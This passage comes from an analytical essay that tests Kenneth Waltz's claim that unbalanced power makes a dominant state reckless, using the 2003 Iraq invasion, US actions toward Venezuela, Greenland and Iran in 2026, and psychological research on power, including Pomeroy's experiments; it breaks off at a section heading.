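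Walt puts more weight on belief. He calls American strategy after the Cold War "liberal hegemony", the use of American power to remake the world in America's image by spreading democracy, human rights, the rule of law and markets. He thinks officials in the 1990s expected this to be fairly easy. Non-democracies resisted, and the United States took on more countries to protect without gaining the resources to do so, while some allies acted recklessly because they had its protection. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Hell of Good Intentions*, the strategy is also connected to power, because a country so strong and secure can pursue ambitious goals even when they are unnecessary and likely to fail.

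Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all followed versions of this strategy, according to The Common Reader's *How the United States is Losing the Great Game*. They were very different presidents, which is a reason to look for a common cause. A review in War on the Rocks argues that Walt does not analyse causes rigorously and that leaders matter more than he allows. It says the United States would probably have shown restraint in Vietnam if Hubert Humphrey had been president in 1965 instead of Lyndon Johnson. That was during the bipolar Cold War, when Waltz would have expected individual leaders to matter less. If they could make that much difference then, they could presumably make more in the 1990s.

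### Venezuela, Greenland and Iran in 2026

In January 2026 the United States raided Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. That month President Donald Trump also threatened to intervene in Iran and pressed to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, an American ally. Oman Observer's *Why power makes leaders see threats everywhere* (2026) links these events to psychological research on feeling powerful. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) argues that the United States was "careless and willful" in the unipolar era but directed its hostility at acknowledged adversaries, whereas under Trump it tries to extract concessions from allies and enemies alike.

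Venezuela fits Waltz's mechanism well, since it was far too weak to endanger the United States or resist it. Greenland fits at first. Danish military intelligence warned in December 2025 that Washington no longer ruled out using force against allies, and Trump later threatened tariffs against European states that opposed annexation. But the outcome was a much milder security agreement, which Trump signed with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland on 22 September, according to ABC News' *Trump signs security agreement with Greenland and Denmark, but isn't 'complete' change* (2026). He claimed "permanent control over security" there but did not get ownership. Diplomats had worked on the wording for months and waited for the right moment to show it to him, according to The Irish Times' *Trump once vowed to 'own' Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026). Much weaker governments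 could still influence the result, even in a case that depended so much on one man's wishes.

The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February, had far worse consequences. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, report that the attackers damaged Iran's air defences, nuclear sites and missile forces. But Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and mines, throwing oil markets into turmoil. The United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles meant for the Pacific. A ceasefire followed in April. In June, Trump signed an agreement under which Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell its oil freely, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) called a major American concession. The accompanying 60-day truce expired on 17 August,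 and Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026) judged that in practice it had held for little more than a week.

The decision to start the war looks like the overconfidence Waltz would expect. The war's course shows that a state can seriously harm a great power without being one. The Loop's *Why regime-change wars return when world order is in transition* offers a rival explanation for the decision, arguing that major powers intervene when the existing order weakens because states are then looking for new alignments. On this account, the war happened because American dominance was declining, not because it was secure.

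A larger difficulty is that the United States may have been behaving like an unchecked power when it was no longer one. Walt, Gvalia and Lebanidze all think unipolarity had ended by 2026, with China now a peer, though other analysts disagree. In *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force* (2023), Toft and Kushi suggested that China's rise could constrain American intervention, but in early 2026 it plainly did not constrain it much.

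Gvalia and Lebanidze attribute this to habit. They argue that Washington has accepted in words that it faces great-power competition but still acts as if nobody could exploit its mistakes. Friedman's theory also predicts a delay, because interests and beliefs formed in safety persist after the safety ends. Habit is a plausible explanation, but if the theory's defenders can attribute rash policy to freedom under unipolarity and to habit afterwards, no rash policy can count against the theory unless they say how long the habit should last.

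Geography offers a more precise answer, because China's strength in East Asia does not protect Venezuela, and power in the Caribbean remains as unbalanced as it was a century ago. This fits the seizure of Maduro better than the war on Iran. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between Trump's two terms. Walt thinks that experienced advisers restrained Trump in his first term and that Trump chose appointees for personal loyalty in his second. China grew no weaker between the two terms, so the change must have come from inside the United States. This is consistent with Waltz's argument that domestic politics matter more when outside pressure is weak, but here the choice of advisers explains more than the distribution of power does.

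### Voters, budgets and casualties

Domestic politics, as well as foreign rivals, can restrain a state. Young Americans who might have to fight in Vietnam had good reason to learn about the war, and Friedman notes that they were more likely to oppose it. He lists Korea, Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan as other conflicts that turned voters against intervention. Health care and pensions also compete with the armed forces for money. *Why seek international organisation approval under unipolarity* draws on interviews with senior American policymakers and finds that winning over Congress was a stronger reason for seeking approval from the United Nations or NATO than fear of soft balancing, in which other states retaliate by diplomatic or economic means.

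These restraints are real, but most take effect after the damage is done. Voters turned against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan once the wars had gone badly, and the war on Iran began less than five years after the last American troops left Kabul. Toft says that the strongest states won about nine in ten of their conflicts in the nineteenth century and only about half by 1950. If defeat did them great harm, we would expect them to fight less often as their odds worsened, yet the United States went on to intervene more.

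Governments can also make the burdens of their policies harder to notice. The United States has had no draft since 1973, so volunteers do the fighting, and it can borrow to pay for wars instead of raising taxes. Its special forces have fought in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Chad and Tunisia with little public attention. Domestic restraint works best when a policy quickly hurts ordinary Americans in a way they notice. In July 2025 Trump put a 40 percent tariff on Brazil to press its government to pardon a former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil refused, and in November, after the tariffs had helped push up American food prices, Trump lifted some of them.

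## The 2003 invasion of Iraq as a test

If Waltz is right about unchecked power, we should expect a dominant state to sometimes fight wars of choice, which its security does not require and no outside power can stop. The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is a useful test because Waltz published his warning in 2000, so he cannot have fitted the argument to this war. Richard Haass, a senior State Department official at the time, calls it a war of choice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Revisiting America's War of Choice in Iraq*. Other writers think that the officials who ordered the war believed they had little choice. The case would count against Waltz if the United States had fought out of necessity, or if it would have invaded even if a strong rival had opposed it.

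### From September 2001 to March 2003

Iraq became an American enemy when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. An American-led coalition drove its army out the next year. The United Nations then kept Iraq under sanctions and sent inspectors to find and destroy its weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological arms). The inspectors left in 1998. That year Congress passed a law making the removal of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, official American policy. But George W. Bush took office in January 2001 promising restraint abroad, and he made no serious move against Saddam before September.

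On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. American forces attacked al-Qaeda's bases in Afghanistan in October, and by the end of November Bush had ordered plans for a war against Iraq. Historians still dispute when he decided to invade. Joseph Stieb compares their answers in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023). Melvyn Leffler dates the decision to January 2003, while Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001. Stieb sides with Mazarr, partly because the administration set a standard for weapons inspections that Iraq was almost bound to fail.

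In September 2002 Bush told the United Nations that Iraq must readmit the inspectors or face overthrow. Congress authorised force in October, the Security Council unanimously demanded disarmament in November, and the inspectors went back. France, Germany and Russia wanted to give them more time, and in early March 2003 declared that they would not let a resolution authorising war pass. France and Russia each had a veto. The United States and Britain gave up on the resolution and invaded on 20 March. Baghdad fell within three weeks.

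This opposition did make the war harder to fight and more expensive. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil, which deprived the invaders of their northern front. In 1991 allies had reimbursed the United States for about $54 billion of the $61 billion it spent on driving Iraq out of Kuwait, whereas in 2003 American taxpayers paid for nearly everything. But none of the objectors offered Iraq arms or troops. According to Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists who published a theory of the war in 2014, Saddam expected Russia or France to hold the Americans back and, if that failed, expected casualties to turn American voters against the campaign. He was wrong on both counts because the United States was so much more powerful. Waltz's prediction that no outside power could stop such a war therefore held. Whether the war also had little to do with security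 depends on why the administration wanted it.

### Fear and the logic of prevention

Leffler interviewed many of the officials involved for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) and concluded that fear had motivated them. They blamed themselves for the September 11 attacks, dreaded another, and thought Saddam might give terrorists his weapons. The timing is Leffler's best evidence. In August 2001 the same people held office, the United States was just as powerful and Saddam was just as defiant, yet nobody was preparing an invasion. Leffler also cites British records from the summer of 2002, in which Bush seems to accept, grudgingly, that Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed.

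Leffler's critics replied in *Roundtable Review 15-6* (Costigliola, Casler and colleagues 2023) that he trusts people who have reputations to repair. One of them, James Lebovic, asked why the invading army gave such low priority to securing the suspected weapons if those weapons were the reason for the invasion. Leffler answered that documents from the time confirm the interviews on this point. He also distinguishes motives from goals. Bush hoped for a democratic Iraq once he had decided to invade, but Leffler argues that this hope was not what led him to invade.

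However, Leffler's own list of motives goes beyond safety at home. It includes preserving the country's ability "to exercise its power in the future", and Leffler thinks officials feared that a rearmed Saddam would limit what the United States could do in the Persian Gulf. A state with fewer interests in the Gulf would have had less to fear from him. Stieb argued in War on the Rocks that Leffler treats ideology as only the promotion of democracy, and so overlooks the belief in American primacy.

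If Leffler is even half right, the invasion is a problem for Waltz's argument. Waltz thought that policy becomes capricious when threats are absent, but the United States contained Iraq through the safe 1990s and invaded it after the deadliest foreign attack in American history. A defender of Waltz can answer that al-Qaeda, not Iraq, carried out that attack, and that only a state with no serious rival could risk responding to one enemy by invading another. This answer is reasonable, but it means that American freedom of action explains the choice of target better than it explains the decision to fight.

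Debs and Monteiro also treat the war as a response to danger, but they explain it more by calculation than by emotion. Building a nuclear weapon takes years, so a stronger state that could see everything would never need to attack. Its threat to go to war as soon as a programme began would deter the weaker state from starting one. This deterrence can fail when a programme might be secret. Suppose that Iraq has a hidden programme with probability *q*, that an Iraqi bomb would harm the United States by *L*, and that an invasion would harm it by *C*. In a much simplified version of their reasoning, the United States does better by invading if *qL* is greater than *C*.

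The administration expected the war to cost about $50 billion. With *q* at 1 percent, invasion would be worthwhile if an Iraqi bomb threatened more than $5 trillion of harm, which a frightened official could believe after September 2001. The same reasoning explains why North Korea, whose nuclear programme was real, escaped invasion. North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in response, so *C* was far higher there. David Lake, whose earlier article they were criticising, also infers from the model that war becomes more likely as its expected cost falls and as uncertainty grows.

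This explanation doesn't depend on impulses, but it gives unbalanced power an important role. Preponderance makes *C* small, and a small *C* justifies war on weak evidence. Even a cautious and fully rational dominant state would then be dangerous to countries it merely suspected. This supports Waltz's claim that unbalanced power is dangerous "whoever wields it" better than his own example of an American president worried about an election.

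But the theory fits badly with what the administration did in the last months before the war. Butt (2019) points out in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* that inspections were reducing the uncertainty. Between November 2002 and March 2003, inspectors made more than seven hundred visits to over five hundred sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They also found nothing at the roughly three dozen locations that American intelligence gave them. Someone who feared an Iraqi bomb should have become less eager for war that winter. The administration had not asked its intelligence agencies for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons until members of Congress demanded one in September 2002. British intelligence had judged in February 2002 that Iraq would need at least five years to build a nuclear device, even if it escaped sanctions.

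Defenders of the preventive explanation can reply that inspectors could show that Iraq had no programme in 2003 but not that it would have none in 2010, and that no promise from Saddam could settle the question. Anyone who thought this way would have wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found. This explains the decision to remove him but not the hurry, since sanctions were still in force. Mueller (2023), in a review of Leffler's book, also notes its suggestion that the administration never really considered whether war was better than leaving things as they were. If so, the administration cannot have been closely following the calculation Debs and Monteiro describe, which requires that comparison.

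### Prestige and ideas

Butt proposes that the United States fought a "performative war" in Iraq so that other states would see it win. In his account, a hegemon depends on other states believing that defiance is hopeless, and the September 11 attacks had damaged that belief. Afghanistan was too weak an opponent for a victory there to restore it. No concession by Saddam could have prevented the war, because a concession would not have demonstrated American military power.

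Private statements by senior officials support this. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said on the evening of the attacks that the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to "prove that we're, you know, big and strong". In a memo to Bush on 30 September, he proposed as a goal "new regimes in Afghanistan and another key State (or two)" that supported terrorism. Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, warned Bush in August 2002 that the United Nations "might be able to solve it", which suggests that Bush wanted something other than disarmament.

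Butt's model for such wars is the British attack on the Zulu kingdom in 1879. Henry Bartle Frere, the senior British official in southern Africa, thought only a military victory would teach the region to obey. Britain had several great-power rivals, but none could protect the Zulus. A state apparently does not need to dominate the world to fight such a war, as long as nobody can check it where it fights.

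Richard Hanania, one of two reviewers in *Article Review Forum 110* (Rovner 2019), finds Butt's argument plausible but notes that Butt has no document in which Bush or his vice president, Dick Cheney, gives this reason. He suggests that officials may have wanted a display of force without admitting it to themselves. That would explain the missing evidence but also make the thesis almost impossible to refute. Hanania adds that Rumsfeld once proposed striking first in South America or Southeast Asia, because the world expected an attack on Afghanistan. The proposal strongly suggests a wish to impress, but it gives little reason to think Iraq was the natural place to do it.

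Other writers explain the war by the ideas behind it. The neoconservatives were a loose movement of American intellectuals and officials who wanted the United States to keep its primacy and use it to spread democracy, with or without allies. More than twenty of them held high positions under Bush, among them Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary. They made a connection between terrorism and Iraq that the facts did not establish, arguing that the answer to terrorism was to change the politics of the Middle East, beginning with Iraq. Bush argued in February 2003 that stable and free nations "do not breed the ideologies of murder". George Tenet, then head of the CIA, later wrote that he doubted weapons were the principal cause of the war, and named "democratic transformation" among the real reasons.

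Butt counters that the available pre-war documents mention a stable and law-abiding Iraq more often than a democratic one, and that the same neoconservatives supported authoritarian governments in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Leffler says Rumsfeld, who controlled much of the planning, "cared not a whit" about promoting freedom. The administration planned the occupation as if democracy would develop on its own. Officials may not have cared about democracy, or they may have believed in it so firmly that they saw no need to plan for it. Bush seems to have believed in it and Rumsfeld did not, so the war probably had no single motive.

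### Realists against the war

On 26 September 2002 thirty-three scholars of international relations paid for an advertisement in the *New York Times* arguing that war with Iraq was not in the American national interest. Waltz, John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt all signed it. In "An Unnecessary War", published in *Foreign Policy* early in 2003, Mearsheimer and Walt argued that the United States could deter Saddam even if he acquired nuclear weapons. He had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, who could not reply in kind, but not against American or Israeli targets in 1991, when he could expect devastating retaliation. They also thought he would be foolish to give a nuclear weapon to al-Qaeda, because he would lose control of it and could still be destroyed for what al-Qaeda did with it.

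The realists had warned in their advertisement that an occupation could last for years, and later events supported them. The war did not test their claim about deterrence, because Saddam had no nuclear weapons.

Deudney and Ikenberry (2017) think realists have been too quick to blame others for the Iraq war. They call it "straightforwardly the result of the pursuit of American hegemonic primacy" and trace that pursuit to an old strand of realist thought, not to liberalism. As defence secretary in 1992, Cheney had commissioned a planning document whose leaked draft made it a goal to prevent any new rival from emerging. Patrick Porter replied in *Iraq: A Liberal War After All* (2018) that ambitions to transform the region had driven the war from the beginning, and that liberalism combined with a superpower's capabilities makes the United States prone to reckless wars.

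The advertisement shows that its signatories did not support the war, but it does not show where the doctrine of primacy came from. Realists have never agreed on how much power a state should want. Waltz thought a state could have too much, a view that conflicted with the 1992 draft long before anyone proposed invading Iraq. But a realist who believes that only dominance brings safety could have welcomed the draft.

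Porter and his opponents both need American preponderance to explain the war, so they are closer on the larger question than their quarrel suggests. Writing about Porter's later book in *Roundtable 13-7 on The False Promise of Liberal Order* (Drieschova, Egeland and colleagues), Alena Drieschova points out that most American liberals supported the war and most European liberals opposed it, so liberal ideas alone cannot explain it. Perhaps Americans judged the project differently because their country had the means to carry it out. But the British government joined the invasion with far weaker forces, and European liberals had other reasons for doubt, so the contrast is only suggestive.

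### What the war cost

Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the violence had directly killed about 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq over twenty years, roughly two thirds of them civilians. Many more died indirectly, from disease and the collapse of services. About 4,500 American troops died before the United States withdrew in 2011. The project estimated that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria by 2023, and that veterans' care up to 2050 would bring the total to $2.9 trillion.

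A cost of $1.8 trillion greatly changes the calculation about preventive war. With a 1 percent chance of a hidden programme, the war would have been worth its cost only if an Iraqi bomb threatened at least $180 trillion in harm, more than the world economy produces in a year.

Iraqis bore most of the burden. The $1.8 trillion comes to about half a percent of what the American economy produced in those twenty years. The war discredited the people who had ordered it and turned voters against similar projects, but it did not exhaust the United States in the way Waltz expected of dominant powers.

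### Iraq with a strong rival in the way

The United States was already almost as free to take Baghdad in the Gulf War of 1991 as it was in 2003, even though the Soviet Union still existed. Moscow had voted to authorise the war, and when Mikhail Gorbachev tried to arrange an Iraqi withdrawal in February 1991, Washington brushed him aside and began its ground attack. The elder President Bush chose to stop the American army well short of Baghdad. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later explained that decision by the limits of the United Nations mandate, their Arab allies' objections and the prospect of occupying a hostile country, and did not credit the Soviet Union.

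A fairer test would put the Soviet Union of the 1970s into the world of 2003. Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in 1972 and bought most of its weapons there, and its northern border lay less than 300 kilometres from Soviet territory. In October 1973, when Moscow hinted that it might send troops to Egypt, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. An American president planning to overthrow Saddam in those conditions would have risked a war with the other superpower. Stieb calls such an invasion far-fetched and notes that historians who emphasise security and those who emphasise hegemony agree that the end of the Cold War was an essential precondition for the 2003 invasion.

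A rival's nuclear weapons alone would not have deterred the United States from invading Iraq. Russia could still have destroyed the United States in 2003, but American leaders did not expect it to fight for Iraq. The rival would also have needed a stake in Iraq and forces close enough to defend it. Even such a rival does not prevent every war, since the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 despite its rivalry with the United States.

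The counterfactual also becomes less certain the further back one takes it. Al-Qaeda grew out of the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and the American troops in Saudi Arabia who angered bin Laden had come for the war over Kuwait. If the Soviet Union had never declined, the attack on New York might not have happened. It is safer to claim only that the same frightened administration would very probably not have invaded Iraq if it had faced a Soviet guarantee of the country in 2002.

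American power therefore made the war possible, but it had done so since 1991, and it also made possible wars against many other weak states that the United States left alone. Stieb suggests that ambitions for hegemony help explain why the target was Iraq, and that the shock of September 2001 explains the timing. Iraq had defied Washington for a decade, American voters detested its ruler, and unlike North Korea it could not make an invasion ruinous. It is harder to say whether another president would have made the same choice. Butt thinks Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 election, would have felt similar pressure for a performative war. In Rovner's forum, Hanania replies that about 97 percent of Republicans in Congress voted to authorise the war, compared with only 43 percent of Democrats.

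## What power does to the people who hold it

Waltz expected any dominant state to bully weak ones, but his theory doesn't explain why different states should have similar impulses. Psychology might offer an explanation. If power changes people in similar ways, different leaders of a dominant state would tend to make similar mistakes, and it would have mattered less whether Gore or Bush was president in 2003. Psychologists have studied the effects of power intensively since about 2000, mostly on students and online volunteers. The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy has applied their ideas to states.

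### Approach and inhibition

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) reviewed earlier research and proposed the theory that still guides much of this work. Powerful people have more access to rewards such as money and praise, and fewer people can stop or punish them. According to the theory, these conditions activate approach, the tendency to pursue what they want. The theory predicts that powerful people will be in a better mood, notice opportunities, make quick automatic judgements and act with little restraint. People with little power face more threats and punishment, which activates inhibition. The theory predicts that they will feel worse, watch for danger, think more carefully and hold back.

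This theory resembles Waltz's account of the unchecked state, since both explain boldness by the absence of anyone who can punish it. But it predicts that the weak will be more alert to danger than the strong, so it does not easily explain why strong states see threats everywhere.

In *From power to action* (2003), Galinsky and two colleagues used a writing task that became standard, in which participants describe a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. In one experiment, an annoying fan then blew on participants as they worked. Of those who had recalled having power, 69 percent moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42 percent of those who had recalled lacking it.

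The best-known finding about perspective-taking, the ability to see things as others see them, comes from a 2006 experiment by Galinsky, the same two colleagues and Ena Inesi. They asked 57 students to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Eight of the 24 students who had recalled having power (33 percent) drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with four of the other 33 (12 percent).

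Nathanael Fast and colleagues studied overconfidence in an experiment with fewer than forty participants, offering a prize for correctly predicting the roll of a die. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll the die personally instead of letting someone else do it, as if that improved the odds. Of those who had recalled lacking power, 58 percent did.

The research on distrust matters most for international politics. Marlon Mooijman and colleagues reported in 2015 that, across nine studies, power made people more suspicious of others and therefore more inclined to punish them as a deterrent. Pomeroy builds on this finding, which conflicts with the 2003 theory's prediction about threats.

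### What has replicated

The perspective-taking result has not replicated. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which it classes as a failure. That attempt was part of Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that tested more than 3,000 people at twenty universities and online, and it found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the forehead experiment in person and adapted it for online volunteers in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect, compared with about 3.6 for the original result.

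The evidence on approach is also mixed. After another team repeated an experiment on power, stereotyping and approach, the original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power*. They acknowledged that the effect on stereotyping was weaker, which they attributed to an unreliable measure, and that power had not increased approach compared with a control group, which they attributed to changed instructions. They still thought the replication largely supported them. The distrust findings appear to depend mainly on studies by the teams that first reported them. Nine studies in one article are more reassuring than a single study, but they share the same researchers and methods.

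When an experiment that has people write about power fails to replicate, the reason may only be that writing about power doesn't make people feel powerful for long. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2015 by giving people real control over money. In their first study, with 478 participants, leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less. Leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more options. The result supports Waltz's distrust of unchecked power, although it concerns greed and opportunity rather than fear.

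Sturm and Antonakis (2013) point out in *Interpersonal Power* that the effects of power are not always bad, and that it gives people freedom to express themselves. If power mostly reveals what people are already like, the danger depends on who holds it, contrary to Waltz's claim that unbalanced power is dangerous "whoever wields it". Waltz is closer to being right if power makes almost everyone more suspicious or reckless.

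### Pomeroy's two main experiments

Waltz sorted the causes of war into three "images": individuals, states and the international system. In an early working paper, *The Psychology of Power*, Pomeroy (2021) called his idea "the first image reversed", because he thinks the balance of power among states changes the individuals who lead them. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2025) argues that people who feel that their state is stronger than another rely more on intuition, including gut feelings, stereotypes and what they already believed. He argues that this tends to make them exaggerate threats, because people relying on intuition are quick to see hostility and slow to consider innocent explanations.

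Pomeroy tested this on 880 adults in Beijing in July 2021. He asked them to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had a 10 percent chance of eventually using nuclear weapons against them. He told a random half that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour, and the other half that the two countries were similar in power. In May 2024 he ran a longer version with 1,434 Americans. In that version, it was uncertain whether the neighbour was developing a bomb, and a third group led a country much weaker than the neighbour.

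| Sample | Comparison | What respondents rated | Effect of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 Beijing adults | Much stronger vs similar | Threat from the neighbour (ten-point scale) | +0.25 |
| 880 Beijing adults | Much stronger vs similar | Support for attacking its nuclear sites (ten-point) | +0.26 |
| 1,434 Americans | Much stronger vs much weaker | The neighbour's aggressive intentions (seven-point) | +0.24 |
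| 1,434 Americans | Much stronger vs much weaker | Fear that other countries would follow with their own bombs (seven-point) | +0.15 |
| 1,434 Americans | Much stronger vs much weaker | Support for attacking its nuclear sites (ten-point) | +1.21 |

All five effects are statistically significant, but the effects on perceived threat are small. Judging from the standard errors, the Beijing effect on threat is about 0.15 standard deviations and the American effect on aggressive intentions is about 0.2. The journal published a one-page erratum to *The Damocles Delusion* on 22 May 2025. The article's online text gives the same effect sizes as the version before the correction.

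### Did power or the odds of success change the answers?

Pomeroy changed the chance of success along with the balance of power. Respondents were told that an attack had a 90 percent chance of stopping the nuclear programme if they led the stronger country, 10 percent if the two countries had similar power, and 5 percent if they led the weaker one. Suppose that a nuclear attack by the neighbour would do harm *L*, and that a strike succeeds with probability *s*. Since the neighbour has a 10 percent chance of using its weapons, a strike reduces the expected harm by 0.1*sL*. That is 0.09*L* for the strong country, 0.01*L* for the equal one and 0.005*L* for the weak one. If the drawbacks of a strike are equivalent to a harm between 0.01*L* and 0.09*L*, a calm and rational leader should attack only from the strong country. The effect on support for an attack can therefore be explained without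 assuming that power changes how leaders think.

Evidence in Pomeroy's supplementary appendix (2024) also supports this. He measured the Americans' sense of power by asking how much control and influence their country had over the neighbour. This sense of power accounted for about 87 percent of the effect on perceived aggressive intentions but only 31 percent of the effect on support for an attack. Most of the extra support for attacking seems to have come from something else, and the better odds of success are the obvious candidate.

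The odds are a weaker explanation of why strong respondents saw more threat. A state that can stop a nuclear programme with 90 percent certainty has less to fear from it, so these respondents should, if anything, have seen less threat. This is the best point in Pomeroy's favour. However, people who want to attack because they expect to succeed may also persuade themselves that the neighbour deserves it. This was more likely in the American survey, where respondents answered questions about the need for risky military action before questions about the neighbour's intentions.

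That question also weakens the evidence for intuition. Pomeroy measured intuitive thinking by asking respondents whether risky action now was better than possible losses later, how urgent the situation seemed and how confident they were in their judgement. He calculated that their answers fully explained the effect of power on perceived threat. But agreeing to risky action is nearly the same as supporting an attack, and a leader with a good chance of stopping a neighbour's bomb has a sound reason to hurry before it is finished. Respondents rated their confidence after they rated the threat, so their answers are not evidence that confidence caused the threat ratings. In a separate experiment with 984 Americans, a 20-second time limit increased the perceived threat from China by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence that hurried thinking raises threat perception, but it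 doesn't show that power makes people think hurriedly.

Pomeroy reports that in the Beijing data, power raised perceived threat most among people who already thought other countries had aggressive intentions towards China. Oddly, the appendix shows that people who held this belief most strongly rated the neighbour as less threatening than others did. Perhaps Pomeroy's coding reversed the answers, in which case power raised perceived threat most among the people who trusted other countries most. Whether or not the coding was reversed, the estimates imply that power reduced perceived threat by about 1.3 points at one extreme of opinion and increased it by 0.7 at the other. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that he found no evidence of power reducing threat perception.

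Pomeroy acknowledges that earlier experiments also give reasons for doubt. In a 2007 study, David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero randomly varied information about military strength and found that people on the stronger side perceived less military threat. In 2013, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, whose scenario Pomeroy adapted, found that the military balance had no effect on support for an attack, but they did not vary the odds of success along with the balance. In 2017, Dustin Tingley found that rising and declining power had mixed effects, though he designed his experiments for another purpose.

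Pomeroy did run one experiment that didn't mention a strike's odds of success. In January 2021 he told 269 Americans that their country's power had either increased or declined substantially over ten years. Those who read about an increase agreed more strongly that the United States faced many security threats, by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was barely statistically significant, and without a group that read about unchanged power, we can't tell whether reading about an increase raised the fear or reading about a decline lowered it. A better test would use a larger sample and vary relative power and the odds of success independently, so that some respondents lead a strong country whose attack would probably fail.

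### Russian elites and American documents

Volunteers who imagine running a country are poor substitutes for people who do, so Pomeroy reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, interviewed face to face in Moscow. They included officials, legislators and military officers, but 140 worked outside foreign policy, in fields such as business, the media and universities. Pomeroy measured their sense of power by whether they thought Russia's influence and military strength had grown since Vladimir Putin became president in 2000.

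Those who thought Russia had become stronger saw more danger. Each one-unit rise in the index of Russian power was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat. It was also associated with a 0.18-point increase on five-point scales for both the perceived danger of NATO enlargement and the perceived hostility of Ukraine. These associations held after Pomeroy controlled for age, sex, military service, hawkish views and ruling-party membership.

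Russian official media said that Putin had restored the country's strength and that the West was trying to bring it down again. People who believed this would rate both Russia's power and the threat to it higher, even if neither belief caused the other. Party membership only partly reflects this belief, since a person can trust the government without joining its party. The survey also asked about Russia's recovery, which doesn't require dominating other countries.

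Another result from the same survey supports Waltz more directly. Respondents who thought Russia's interests extended beyond its territory rated the danger of NATO enlargement 0.75 points higher, as one would expect if wider interests give a state more to worry about. But they rated Ukraine as less hostile than other respondents did. Pomeroy takes this as a sign that wider interests change which threats people see, while a sense of power raises threat perception in general.

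For direct evidence about a government, Pomeroy used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published record of diplomacy, much of it once secret. He downloaded 300 volumes covering 1945 to 1988, which contain more than 142 million words. In March 1970, President Richard Nixon told his advisers that the United States was "the first nation in the world in strength". At the same meeting, a senior defence official listed a series of worries about Soviet missiles.

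To go beyond examples, Pomeroy used software that counts how often words occur within six words of each other and gives each word 300 coordinates, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. He measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that point in the same direction. Words for American strength were closer to words for a foreign threat than words for American weakness were. The difference in similarity was 0.081 for the Soviet Union, 0.079 for China and 0.061 for the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. When he blended in words such as "feel" and "instinct" to hold intuition constant, the differences shrank by just under 30 percent.

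All these differences are positive and statistically significant, but closeness between words is weak evidence about fear. An official who writes "we must be stronger because the Soviet threat is growing" puts strength and threat side by side because the threat prompts the wish for strength. Pomeroy's list of strength words also includes "able" and "capability", which defence officials use constantly about enemy forces. He tried to fix this by averaging the list with "us", "we" and "our", but the average can't show whose capability a sentence describes. The Soviet Union could also have destroyed the United States for much of the period, so forceful language about danger was often justified.

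### From individuals to governments

If power does make individuals see more threats, Pomeroy sees little reason to expect the effect to disappear in government, though he avoids strong claims about states as a whole. Leaders identify with their country, so they can feel its strength as their own, and other researchers have found that hawkish biases survive group discussion. Intelligence agencies, written procedures and advisers who disagree might still correct a president's error.

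The record of real governments gives him some support. President Lyndon Johnson became convinced that enemies at home and abroad were conspiring to ruin his policy in Vietnam, and berated the director of the CIA for failing to find evidence of it. The agency had done its job, but Johnson did not change his mind. In 2002 the Bush administration did not request a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons until Congress insisted. Procedures can correct a leader's intuition only if the leader uses them, and a powerful state can ignore its experts for longer than a weak one can.

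The difference between personal power and state power is a harder problem. The president of a small country commands ministers, soldiers and police, and may face fewer limits at home than an American president does. If commanding people makes leaders exaggerate threats, leaders of weak states should exaggerate them too. Pomeroy's argument requires the feeling of power to come from comparing one's state with others, but most of the psychological research concerns bosses and subordinates.

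People in laboratories and offices also belong to groups that can restrain them. Keltner and other colleagues (2008) later proposed a model in which subordinates limit powerful people by forming alliances and damaging the reputations of those in power. Balancing and diplomatic criticism restrain states in a similar way, but when power is unbalanced, little besides criticism remains. The model gives some reason to expect a dominant state to behave worse than a powerful person in an ordinary group, though nobody has tested this with states.

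### Does the dominant state feel safe or afraid?

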